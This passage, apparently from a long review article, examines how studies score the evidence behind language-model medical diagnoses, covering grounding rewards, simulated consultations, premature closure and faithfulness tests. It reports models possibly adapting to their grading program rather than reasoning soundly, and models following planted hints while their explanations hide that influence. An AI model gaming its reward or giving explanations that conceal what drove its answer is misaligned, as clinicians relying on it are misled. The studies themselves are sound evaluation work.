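Suppose a system diagnoses pneumonia in the woman with the hip replacement and cites a shadow on her radiograph. The program might classify this reasoning as neither implied nor contradicted by the examination section and score it 0.05. The imaging section describes a clear radiograph, so the program might give a 2% probability that this section implies the reasoning and a 95% probability that it contradicts the reasoning. The score for the imaging section would then be −0.93, which is also the final score.

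This rule can miss invented findings. If the reasoning also mentioned her breathlessness and swollen calf, and it scored 0.95 against the examination section, the final score would be 0.95 and would not reflect the invented shadow.

Tamo and colleagues count a diagnosis as grounded if its score is above 0.5, contradicted if below −0.5, and weak if in between. Each diagnosis is also either correct or incorrect, which gives six possible outcomes.

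| Reasoning | Diagnosis correct | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Evidence-based | Grounded error |
| **Weak** | Weakly supported | Unsupported error |
| **Contradicted** | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

"Hallucination" here applies only to wrong diagnoses. A correct diagnosis whose reasoning contradicts the record is called a "lucky guess", even if the reasoning contains an invented test result. Reasoning counts as "grounded" if it matches the record, even if it does little to support the diagnosis.

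### Eight models before training

The published results give four of the outcomes, with the two weak ones combined, and the grounded share of correct diagnoses. The rest follows by arithmetic. Dividing the evidence-based share by the grounded share of correct diagnoses gives the accuracy. Grounded errors are whatever remains after subtracting the published categories, which for Llama-3.2-3B gives

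100 − 31.8 (evidence-based) − 16.5 (weak) − 6.2 (lucky guesses) − 11.6 (hallucinations) = 33.9%

The same calculation works for all eight models. The percentages refer to each model's top three diagnoses, so one patient contributes up to three.

| Model | Correct | Evidence-based | Lucky guess | Grounded error | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 31.8% | 6.2% | 33.9% | 11.6% |
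| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 27.4% | 11.5% | 23.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 43.8% | 9.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 35.1% | 8.9% | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 31.0% | 14.3% | 21.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62% | 39.1% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 62% | 24.9% | 26.0% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 58% | 30.8% | 17.9% | 21.4% | 14.4% |

Gemma-3-27B and GPT-oss-20B were equally accurate, but 39.1% of Gemma's diagnoses were evidence-based, compared with 24.9% of GPT-oss-20B's. GPT-oss-20B had slightly more lucky guesses than evidence-based diagnoses.

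Grounding also did not indicate which of GPT-oss-20B's diagnoses to trust. Its grounded diagnoses were correct 61% of the time and its other diagnoses 62%. Llama-3.2-3B's grounded diagnoses were correct 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest, so checking its reasons against the chart would have helped a doctor slightly in judging which diagnoses to trust.

Part of GPT-oss-20B's low score could come from its writing style, because a program that judges whether one text implies another may handle some styles better than others. Tamo and colleagues did not have doctors mark the same answers. All eight models are openly available and trail the best commercial ones, so these rates may not apply to the systems hospitals are most likely to buy.

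### Training on both scores

Tamo and colleagues then trained five of the models to improve both scores. Each model wrote eight answers for each training patient. The researchers scored each answer with the weighted reward, and the training made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average of the eight.

Llama-3.2-3B improved the most. The figures for weakly supported diagnoses, unsupported errors and grounded errors all come from the same kind of subtraction.

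| Outcome for Llama-3.2-3B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| Weakly supported | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Lucky guess | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Grounded error | 33.9% | 24.0% |
| Unsupported error | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Hallucination | 11.6% | 2.4% |

Most of the rise in evidence-based diagnoses came from better accuracy. If the grounded share of correct diagnoses had stayed the same, the rise in accuracy from 44% to 70% would have brought evidence-based diagnoses to 51%. So about 19 points of the 30-point rise came from more correct diagnoses, and about 11 came from a larger share of them being grounded.

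After training, the model made far fewer errors, but the remaining ones were harder to spot. The proportion of wrong diagnoses with grounded reasoning rose from 60% to 81%, so a doctor who looked up the cited findings in the chart would have caught a smaller share of the errors.

The three Gemma models gained less, with evidence-based diagnoses rising by 5 to 7 points. For Gemma-3-4B, they rose from 35.1% to 42.4%, but grounded errors (well-argued mistakes) rose almost as much, from 23.4% to 29.3%. A hospital that saw only the figure for evidence-based diagnoses wouldn't know about the increase in errors.

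Llama-3.2-3B diagnosed slightly better when it was rewarded only for correctness than when the reward also included grounding, but its grounding was worse. Its F1 for the top three diagnoses was 57.5 rather than 54.5, and its average grounding score was 0.56 rather than 0.77. Training the model to copy good example answers, the more common method, raised its accuracy but doubled its rate of lucky guesses to 12.2%. It had apparently learned what a good answer looks like without learning to tie the reasons to the patient.

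### One measure as both reward and test

The same program rewarded grounding during training and measured it in the test. A model trained this way may score higher because it has learned to give sound reasons, or only because it has learned to write sentences that the program rates highly, such as close copies of the record.

Tamo and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a second program that had played no part in the training. All five models still improved, but by less. Evidence-based diagnoses rose by 5 to 30 points when measured with the original program and by 1 to 16 with the second. Hallucinations fell by 1.5 to 13 points with the original and by 0.3 to 1.8 with the second.

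The researchers suggest that the second program measured smaller gains because it had no medical training. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that part of the original gain came from adapting to the original program. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a third judge with medical training, ideally a doctor. Because the second program can only check grounding, some of the improvement it confirmed must reflect the better diagnoses.

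An example in the paper gives another reason for caution. A man with chest pain had a troponin level of 4.67 (troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), a stress test showing an abnormality near the tip of the heart, and clots in the same area. One version of the model correctly diagnosed a heart attack and cited all three findings, but the program scored its reasoning −0.35. Another version scored 0.14, although it put a narrowing in one artery at 50% where the paper's summary of the record gives 80%. Judging by the excerpts printed in the paper, the program gave the less accurate explanation the higher score, though the omitted parts of the reasoning may have contained errors.

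### When the two scores agree

In some studies, scores for diagnosis and reasoning are strongly correlated. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten models on 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists had set the reference diagnoses. The rank correlation between diagnosis and reasoning scores was 0.85. If the correlation were this high everywhere, scoring the evidence separately would add little.

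However, the scores came from a jury of three language models that were given the tested model's answer and the experts' reference, but not the patients' records. The jury couldn't have detected an invented D-dimer result because it couldn't check which tests the patient had had. It could judge little more than whether the reasoning was coherent and fitted the reference, and reasoning for the right diagnosis will usually fit better than reasoning for the wrong one.

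The correlation probably isn't all an artefact. The specialist panels, who had the records, each scored one model answer per case, and the jury's marks for reasoning correlated with theirs at 0.66, although the jury had no records. A second group of human experts, also working without the records, agreed less closely with the panels (0.31). More capable models may also be better at both diagnosis and argument. But a jury with the records might have found more correct diagnoses supported by false evidence.

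### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Published cases are tidier than ordinary practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined advice that GPT-4o gave during real consultations at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who aren't physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. Staff could press a button to send their notes to the model, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

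A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of the responses (3.4%). Some errors came from misread abbreviations. For example, GPT-4o took "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. In another response, it made the ungrounded claim that a patient had no signs of dehydration, when the notes didn't mention hydration.

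The panel rated the reasoning about possible diagnoses as strong in 83% of responses and incomplete in 15%. Fewer than 2% had major gaps or were irrelevant. In one of the worst responses, GPT-4o didn't suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, though a pregnancy outside the womb can cause such pain and can be fatal.

Potentially harmful advice appeared in 115 responses (7.8%), and invented content appeared in 50. At least 65 of the potentially harmful responses therefore contained no invented content that the panel noticed. The potential harm came mostly from unsuitable medicines and omitted serious diagnoses. A grader who checked only whether each statement matched the notes would have missed more than half of the potentially harmful responses.

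Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases. After helpful advice, they changed a risky plan in 118 cases and kept one in 362. They may have followed harmful advice at a higher rate because following it often meant leaving their plan alone, rather than because it was more persuasive. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that many involved the model endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had come to harm.

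The study doesn't report diagnostic accuracy. The panel had the notes and the advice but no later test results to establish a reference diagnosis, so nobody can work out how many correct diagnoses had poor evidence. The notes often included the clinician's own diagnosis, and GPT-4o could earn a "strong" rating by correctly agreeing with it. The panel judged nearly a quarter of the original notes inadequate or in need of significant improvement, so GPT-4o sometimes lacked much of the case.

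### Why the rates can't be compared directly

Put side by side, the published rates of flawed evidence run from 3% to 68%.

| Study | Model | Rate | Share of what | What counted as a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V | 35.5% | Correct answers | A physician found a fault in the image description, knowledge or reasoning |
| Maharana and colleagues | Several | Nearly 68% | Explanations | Experts judged the reasoning incorrect |
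| Tamo and colleagues | GPT-oss-20B | 59.8% | Correct diagnoses | A program scored the grounding at 0.5 or lower |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | 25.8% | All answers | The image description conflicted with a model's reference |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3.4% | Consultations | Physicians found invented or inaccurate content |

Some of the spread comes from different denominators. Jin's 35.5% is 60 answers as a share of the correct answers, and the same 60 are 29% of all 207 answers. MedR-Bench calculates its factuality rates over single reasoning steps, not whole explanations.

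The definition of a flaw matters more. In the same 1,469 consultations from the Kenyan study, 3.4% of responses had invented content and 17% had less than strong reasoning about the possible diagnoses. Either figure could be reported as the rate of flawed evidence.

Error rates for GPT-4o vary so widely between studies that a single rate may be a poor measure of the model itself. Physicians found invented content in 3.4% of its responses in Kenya. Specialists in rheumatoid arthritis found flaws in 60–80% of its explanations, depending on the arrangement, and clinicians rated 95% of its electrocardiogram readings less than fully correct. GPT-4o may have changed somewhat between these studies, but not enough to explain a gap that large. Commenting on notes about a cough is easier than reading an electrocardiogram, and the graders were looking for different things.

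Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Gemma-3-27B and GPT-oss-20B diagnosed the same 1,000 patients, and the same program scored their reasons. The 14-point gap between them in evidence-based diagnoses therefore can't come from easier cases or a looser definition. The scoring program could still favour one model's style, and having a doctor mark a few dozen answers would help to reveal this.

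## Findings when the system must gather the evidence

A system that receives a complete case is given every recorded finding. In a clinic, somebody has to ask for most of them. Suppose that, for the woman with the hip replacement, a system is told only that she is 62 and has suddenly become breathless. It learns about her operation only if it requests her history, and about her calf only if it requests an examination. Its justification can therefore lack a finding because the system never requested it.

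When the system must gather the evidence, graders also have to check the grounding of its answer against the transcript of the consultation, not the chart. The chart may record a swollen calf, but a system that never requested an examination hasn't received that entry. If it cites the swelling anyway, it has invented the finding, even if the finding happens to be true.

### The same patients with and without a complete record

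Zhan and colleagues had 15 models diagnose the 468 simulated patients in ROUNDS-Bench twice. The first time, each model read the complete record. The second time, it started with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and had ten turns to find out more.

In each turn, the model being tested could request one thing: the history of the illness, the past medical history, the physical examination or a named test. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, played the patient and copied the answer word for word from the record. It gave no information in reply to "Tell me everything", and if the record had no result for a test, it replied that the test had not been done yet. The tested model could give its diagnosis, with three pieces of evidence, at any point.

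All 15 models became less accurate. The table shows seven of them, with the strict evidence score (StrictEQ) for the second round.

| Model | Accuracy with the complete record | Accuracy when asking | StrictEQ when asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.2% | 49.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.4% | 48.3% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 59.2% | 46.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7% | 45.1% | 52.1% |
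| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.4% | 39.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 47.0% | 23.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.5% | 36.5% | 44.0% |

Zhan and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 12.75% on average and evidence quality by 24.36%. The accuracy figure is in percentage points, since the 15 separate falls average almost exactly 12.75 points. Average accuracy went from about 48% to 35%, so the models lost roughly a quarter of their correct diagnoses.

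The 24.36% fall in StrictEQ is probably in percentage points as well, because the paper describes evidence quality as falling more than accuracy. StrictEQ averaged about 37% in the second round, so a fall of 24.36 points would mean it started near 61%. A relative fall of 24.36% would mean it started near 49% and dropped about 12 points, slightly less than accuracy did.

The paper focuses on unsupported correct diagnoses, but its table gives as much reason to worry about answers that earn full marks for evidence while the diagnosis is wrong or only partly right. StrictEQ was higher than accuracy in at least eight of the 15 models. The weakest model scored so low on both that the comparison hardly matters. For Qwen2.5-32B the difference was 10 points, so at least 47 patients got a fully evidenced answer without a fully correct diagnosis. By comparison, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave at least 32 patients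 a correct diagnosis without full evidence.

A system that gathers its own evidence can easily produce a wrong answer that is well supported. Suppose it learns that the woman is breathless and was recently in hospital, diagnoses pneumonia, and never requests the radiograph. Everything it cites is in the transcript, and nothing there contradicts the diagnosis. A grader would need the full chart to notice that a clear radiograph was available on request.

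It is uncertain which model scores highest on evidence, because the paper reports two different scores for DeepSeek-v3. It ranks first if its score is 54.3%, as in the text, but behind both Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B if it is 50.2%, as in the table.

Some of the fall in accuracy comes from the rules of the test. The paper prints one sample record, for a 44-year-old man with chills and aching joints. It contains four imaging studies, an electrocardiogram, a catheter test, a biopsy and a set of blood tests. Gathering all of these, plus the history and examination, would take at least 11 requests, but the models had ten turns and instructions to order tests only when necessary. Even an excellent doctor would have missed some information under the same rules.

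The simulator also made the task easier by returning the whole physical examination section in response to one request, so a model didn't have to request an examination of the woman's leg specifically.

Accuracy in such tests also depends heavily on the cases. In ROUNDS-Bench, most models averaged above 50% on cases adapted from exam questions, but average accuracy was below 35% on cases from published case reports. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generated new patients from a database of diseases and symptoms, which makes memorised answers unlikely, and allowed models 15 turns. The 15 models tested scored between 48% and 73%. ClinDEF's separate quality score doesn't measure evidence quality alone, because one of its seven parts is whether the diagnosis was correct.

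### Asking the right questions

A longer consultation doesn't remove the problem. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations of up to 50 turns. The simulated patient answered only the question it was asked, in plain language, and a second program supplied test results and images from the original report. Every model was less accurate in these consultations than when it was given the complete case.

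Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes mainly from poor questions rather than missing medical knowledge, since the same models diagnosed the same patients more accurately when given all the evidence. They also found that weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest models once they had the right questions.

That argument is good but not conclusive, because a complete case report contains the doctors' choices as well as their findings. If a report mentions a salivary gland biopsy, a model can infer what the doctors suspected, whatever the biopsy showed. Some of the accuracy with complete cases may come from hints like this, which a model working from a complaint doesn't get.

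*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) looked more closely at which facts a model requests. The main experiment used 181 cases that GPT-5.5 could diagnose from the complete record. In one condition, GPT-5.5 requested facts without knowing what they would show. In the other, it first read the whole case except the diagnosis, then picked the facts it considered most useful. A fresh copy of the model then diagnosed the patient from those facts alone.

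| Number of requests or chosen facts | Facts requested blind | Facts picked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% correct | 55.8% correct |
| 3 | 33.1% correct | 73.5% correct |
| 12 | 52.5% correct | 77.3% correct |

Wasted requests explain part of the gap. Of GPT-5.5's first six requests, 58.7% produced a new fact, 25.3% repeated one it already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the record. But when Ling compared equal numbers of facts, the ones picked afterwards still led to the correct diagnosis in 63.0% of cases, compared with 33.1% for the ones GPT-5.5 had requested. Giving it a menu of the available facts, with the results hidden, didn't help. In 64.6% of cases, GPT-5.5 made six requests without obtaining the fact it later ranked most useful.

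No doctor could match the model that chose facts after reading the record, and Ling doesn't present it as a usable method. That model would pick the woman's CT scan first because her record shows that the scan found a clot. Before the scan, a clot was likely but not certain, and a negative result would have left her breathlessness unexplained. Part of the 40-point gap at three facts therefore comes from the model having already seen which tests were positive, so the gap overstates how badly GPT-5.5 chose.

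Better questioning can recover some of the lost accuracy. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects basic details about the patient first, summarises the conversation before each diagnosis, and uses its current list of candidate diseases to choose the next question. On 4,421 cases, it improved accuracy by 10.3% over a simpler system and closed 52.3% of the gap to a system with full information. If the 10.3% gain is in percentage points, the original gap was about 20 points.

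The questions themselves are harder to score. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' requests with the course of events in published cases, and found trade-offs between covering the recorded steps, following their order and using few turns. A model that departs from the recorded order may still be investigating sensibly, so a low score for order is weak evidence of a bad consultation.

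### Finding a fact and using it

The two checks in *EviDx* show how often a system obtains a finding and then leaves it out of its reasoning. These results are for 100 JAMA Network cases, with the models able to request sections of a patient's electronic record and consult medical literature.

| Model | Reference evidence found | Reference evidence used in the final reasoning | Correct open-ended diagnosis |
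|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 70.9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 64.0% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.8% | 61.6% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.9% | 37.0% | 10% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.6% | 15.1% | 3% |

The three larger models found nearly everything on the list but left about a third of it out of their reasoning. This seems to contradict Ling and Ravenda, who attribute the problem to the search, but the difference probably comes from the setting. In EviDx, a model picks from a menu of record sections, and a control program can make it continue if it tries to stop after opening too few. Finding evidence this way is much easier than getting it from a patient who answers one question at a time.

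The score for using evidence partly rewards copying. When Llama3.1-8B read the whole case at once, 63.8% of the reference evidence appeared in its reasoning, compared with 15.1% when it had to request records. The paper suggests that models reading a case directly often copy passages into their answers. The extra evidence did not improve Llama's accuracy, which was 3% both ways. The score also depends on reference lists that GPT-5.2 compiled. Physicians checked only a subset, so a doctor might consider some of the omitted items unnecessary.

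### Premature closure

Doctors sometimes settle on a diagnosis before they have enough information, an error known as premature closure. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, extend the term to models that answer when they should ask for clarification, decline or refer the question to someone else. When they removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions, five leading models still chose one of the remaining options 55–81% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety reduced premature closure but didn't eliminate it.

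Feng and colleagues marked the point in each case at which the evidence becomes sufficient, so they could measure when a model should have committed, whereas a question with no right answer shows only that it commits too readily. Their models received findings one at a time in a fixed order, without asking questions, and after each finding either waited or gave a final answer. An average case has 25.6 findings, and the marked point comes at around the 21st, so a model has to wait through most of the case.

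Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 24.6%. Turning on the models' reasoning mode made early answers much more common. All seven models tested this way answered too early in at least 94% of cases, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B's answers fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. More reasoning about a few findings apparently made the models more willing to commit to an answer. Longer reasoning did not reliably help in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* either, where information also arrives in stages. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 0.657 out of 2 for its diagnoses, compared with 0.718 for the ordinary version.

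Some models had the opposite fault. Claude Opus 4.8 never answered in 59.8% of Feng's cases, which counted as failures. It was right in about 85% of the cases it did answer, but its overall accuracy was 34.2%. The instructions printed in the paper don't state how many findings the model will receive, so it may sometimes have withheld an answer pending another finding when there were none left.

To test whether early answers cause errors, Feng and colleagues took the cases in which a model had answered too soon and prevented it from answering before the marked point. Accuracy in those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) also reports that models corrected more of their own mistakes when they held back an answer.

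A hospital can't use that block because nobody marks the decisive finding in advance. Feng and colleagues built a practical substitute that lets an answer through only after a second call to the model accepts the diagnosis and quotes the patient's record exactly. The system also looks up findings that distinguish easily confused diseases. With this system, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early answers fell from 50.2% to 14.9%, and its accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.6%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of early answers barely changed, but its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 85.3%, mostly because it stopped leaving cases unanswered.

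EviDx's control program lets a model finish only when the model has opened enough of the record and its stated probabilities favour a few diagnoses strongly enough. In one case, a patient had bleeding from the gut caused by a Meckel's diverticulum, a small pouch in the intestine, but the scan for it was falsely negative. Ministral3-8B accepted the scan and gave the wrong diagnosis when it ran without the control program, but reached the right one when the program made it keep looking.

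The control mattered more for weak models. It blocked Qwen3-8B 492 times on the 100 JAMA cases. The model's multiple-choice accuracy was 30% without the control and 44% with it. GPT-5.2 went from 59% to 63%, which could be chance with so few cases. An overconfident model can pass the probability condition easily, because the probabilities are its own estimates.

An early diagnosis can be useful in practice. A scan will settle whether the woman with the hip replacement has an embolism, but her doctors need advice before it is done. "Probably an embolism, so scan her now" would be excellent advice. Feng's models couldn't say this, because they could only wait or give a final answer. The results show that these models commit too soon when an answer is final. A system that can label its diagnosis as provisional might do less harm.

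### The order of the findings

The woman's diagnosis shouldn't depend on whether her doctor hears about the calf before or after the radiograph. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the marked point and left the rest unchanged. In 29.0–52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two orders led to different diagnoses or the model answered in only one of them.

The probabilities the models gave the ten candidate diseases changed much less. When a model reached the marked point in both orders, they were nearly the same. Order seems to have mainly affected when the models gave a diagnosis. If a suggestive finding arrives early, the model may answer before it sees the finding that would have changed its diagnosis.

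Misleading findings had a more lasting effect. For 318 cases, the researchers chose a wrong diagnosis and invented two findings that supported it, one weak and one strong. The strong finding, when inserted early, reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. Some change is reasonable, since a real shadow on the woman's radiograph should make a doctor take pneumonia more seriously. But the models still gave the wrong disease a higher probability after all the genuine evidence had arrived. The invented finding also influenced them when it came after the marked point, even though the evidence had already excluded that disease.

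Text with no diagnostic value could affect the model's responses. In 5.5–34.4% of comparisons, the model's next response was different after a repeated finding than after an irrelevant sentence inserted at the same point. Real charts contain a lot of repeated and irrelevant text, so two hospitals with different note-taking habits could get different advice about the same patient.

### Rewarding a system for what it finds out

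Developers can train a model to investigate more thoroughly. *TrustMed-RL*, published in October 2026, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that interviews simulated patients with rare diseases, orders tests and consults specialists. For cases with medical images, its reward for a diagnosis is

reward = *d* × (0.10 + 0.90 × √*c*)

where *d* is the credit for a correct diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the share of the image records for which the model has obtained a specialist's report. A fully correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, 0.74 with half and 1 with all of them. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing however many reports the model collects. This avoids the weakness of EvidenceRL's weighted sum, in which good reasoning could make up for a wrong diagnosis.

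The researchers tested the model on 2,500 cases. They also counted how often it both was correct and had obtained results from at least half of the available tests.

| Model | Correct | Correct, with at least half of the test results | Average share of test results obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% | 53.5% |
| TrustMed-RL | 37.1% | 32.5% | 73.2% |
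| The same model before reward training | 24.7% | 18.8% | 57.1% |

TrustMed-RL and GPT-4o were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o lost 12.2 points under the stricter rule, while TrustMed-RL lost only 4.6. GPT-5 scored higher than both on each measure. A small part of each drop is an artefact, because 48 cases had no test results to obtain and automatically failed the stricter rule.

A system can obtain half the results and still lack good evidence. Suppose the woman's record contains five tests, and a system orders only the radiograph and the CT scan. It fails because it has only two of the five results, even though the CT scan settles the diagnosis. Another system could order the other three tests, guess "embolism" and pass.

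The reward has the same weakness, and it does not penalize the cost or risk of a test. TrustMed-RL used an average of 17.8 turns on examinations and tests, compared with GPT-5's 12.8, yet both models averaged 8.5 actions that revealed something new. Reward training also reduced the share of images showing the wrong part of the body that the model caught, from 73.3% to 52.6%.

The physicians reviewed 200 consultations and gave a 4 or 5 to 83.0% for grounding, 79.0% for interpreting the findings, and 72.0% for using new evidence to revise the diagnosis. But they reviewed only consultations in which the automated grader had accepted the diagnosis, so their ratings don't cover the 62.9% of test cases that the model got wrong.

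A doctor using the system would need to know how often wrong diagnoses are well grounded, because she doesn't know which diagnoses are correct. Suppose the 83.0% figure holds for all correct diagnoses. Then about 31% of all answers are both correct and well grounded. If 20% of wrong diagnoses are also well grounded, they make up another 13% of all answers, and a well-grounded answer is right 71% of the time. If 83% of wrong diagnoses are well grounded, a well-grounded answer is right only 37% of the time, the same as for answers overall, and checking the evidence wouldn't help her decide whether to believe the diagnosis.

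## Testing whether the evidence influenced the answer

An answer can get full marks for evidence and still be unfaithful, because something other than the cited evidence may have produced the diagnosis. Suppose a system diagnoses embolism in every breathless patient whose notes contain the words "hip replacement", then lists whichever textbook signs of embolism appear in the chart. For the woman with the hip replacement, it would cite her swollen calf and clear radiograph, which are real and relevant. But it would give the same diagnosis to another breathless patient with a hip replacement who had normal calves, a fever and a shadow on the radiograph.

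A rubric can't detect whether the evidence influenced the answer, so Jiang and colleagues call for a separate test that changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes. Asking the model what would change its answer is a poor substitute, because models often mispredict how a change to the prompt would affect their output. Removing an image or the correct option, as in the experiments described earlier, can expose guessing, but testers have to change the case one piece at a time to learn which findings mattered.

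### Influences missing from the explanation

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models ambiguous questions about two people, with a weak clue about each. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models' explanations could hide the influence of a social stereotype, because the clues offered a more acceptable reason for the same choice.

Matton and colleagues tested models on 30 MedQA questions. They removed one piece of information at a time and measured how much each model's answers changed, then compared this with how often its explanations mentioned that information. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question to limit the effect of random variation.

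One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed most when the researchers removed her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented), but its explanations never mentioned this detail. The explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which affected the answers about a fifth as much.

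Across the 30 questions, the correlation between influence and mentions was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the models.

Testers can also add something to a question that could sway the answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used 100 MedQA questions, each with an added hint that named a wrong option. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. About half of Claude's explanations mentioned the hint, while almost none of the other two models' explanations did.

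A model that follows a hint may be deferring to its user, but a doctor still needs to know that the hint influenced the answer. Real notes can contain similar hints. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) points out that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. If the woman's notes wrongly said "known pulmonary embolism", a system might repeat that diagnosis and cite only her calf as evidence. Her doctor would then think the system had reached the diagnosis independently, when it had repeated an error from her notes.

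Linzmayer and Elhadad added misleading sentences to 1,153 questions and checked whether three models mentioned them. Depending on the model and the kind of sentence, 10–93% of the visible answers didn't mention the added sentence, but only 2–19% of the reasoning traces (the text a model produces before its answer) left it out. GPT-5.4's answers left out a bare assertion of the wrong answer 87% of the time and an invented clinical claim 52% of the time. Doctors usually see only the answer, so they would often miss that a misleading sentence had influenced it.

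### Removing what the model cited

Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

The researchers report that the removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but the two rates are calculated from very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5 initially got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its improvement rate is based on only eight questions and its harm rate on 92. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points after the removals, so more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

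Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. In one of their examples, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features but changed when they removed the heart defect.

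Removing three of the five concepts changed the answer, so the case scored 0.60. However, two of those three concepts were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", which are conclusions rather than findings. The case description printed in the paper mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

Removing a cited concept changed the answer less often when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But models are often less sure of their wrong answers, and might have changed some of them if asked the same question again. This explanation fits another result: removals changed answers more often on questions that the models already answered inconsistently. Asking each original question several times, with nothing removed, would show how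 many of the changes were due to chance.

Correct answers may also have more support than they need. If the woman's chart omitted her swollen calf, her operation, sudden breathlessness and clear radiograph would still point to an embolism, so a careful doctor wouldn't change the diagnosis either. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes the same objection to the test by Afolabi and colleagues, that removing one step can't show whether the step was unnecessary or the remaining text duplicates it.

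Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. They warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The advice is sensible, but the 8.8% is weak evidence for it, because even two answers from the same model to the same question shared only about 3–14% of their concepts. The measure may count different wordings of one finding as different concepts.

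### Measuring findings in combination

Liao and colleagues deal with overlapping evidence by hiding findings in groups. They split each case into separate findings, eight per case in their main dataset, DDXPlus. Then they show the model different combinations of these findings, always with the same list of possible diagnoses, and ask it to reply with only the letter of the diagnosis it chooses.

The model assigns a probability to each letter, and the logarithm of that probability is the diagnosis's score. The researchers then calculate a margin, which is how far the diagnosis is ahead of its nearest rival:

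*v*(*T*) = *s*(*d*, *T*) − the highest *s*(*c*, *T*) among the other diagnoses *c*

Here *d* is the diagnosis under test, *T* is the set of findings shown, and *s* is the score. The margin is positive when the model scores *d* above its rivals and negative when it scores a rival higher. The margin can show a change in these scores even when the chosen letter stays the same.

The joint effect of a group of findings *S* is the part of the change in margin that its smaller subgroups don't explain:

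*I*(*S*) = the sum of (−1)ⁿ × *v*(*T*) over every subset *T* of *S*

where *n* is the number of findings in *S* that *T* leaves out. Suppose a model gives these margins for embolism in the woman with the hip replacement:

| Findings shown | Margin for embolism |
|---|---|
| Neither | −1 |
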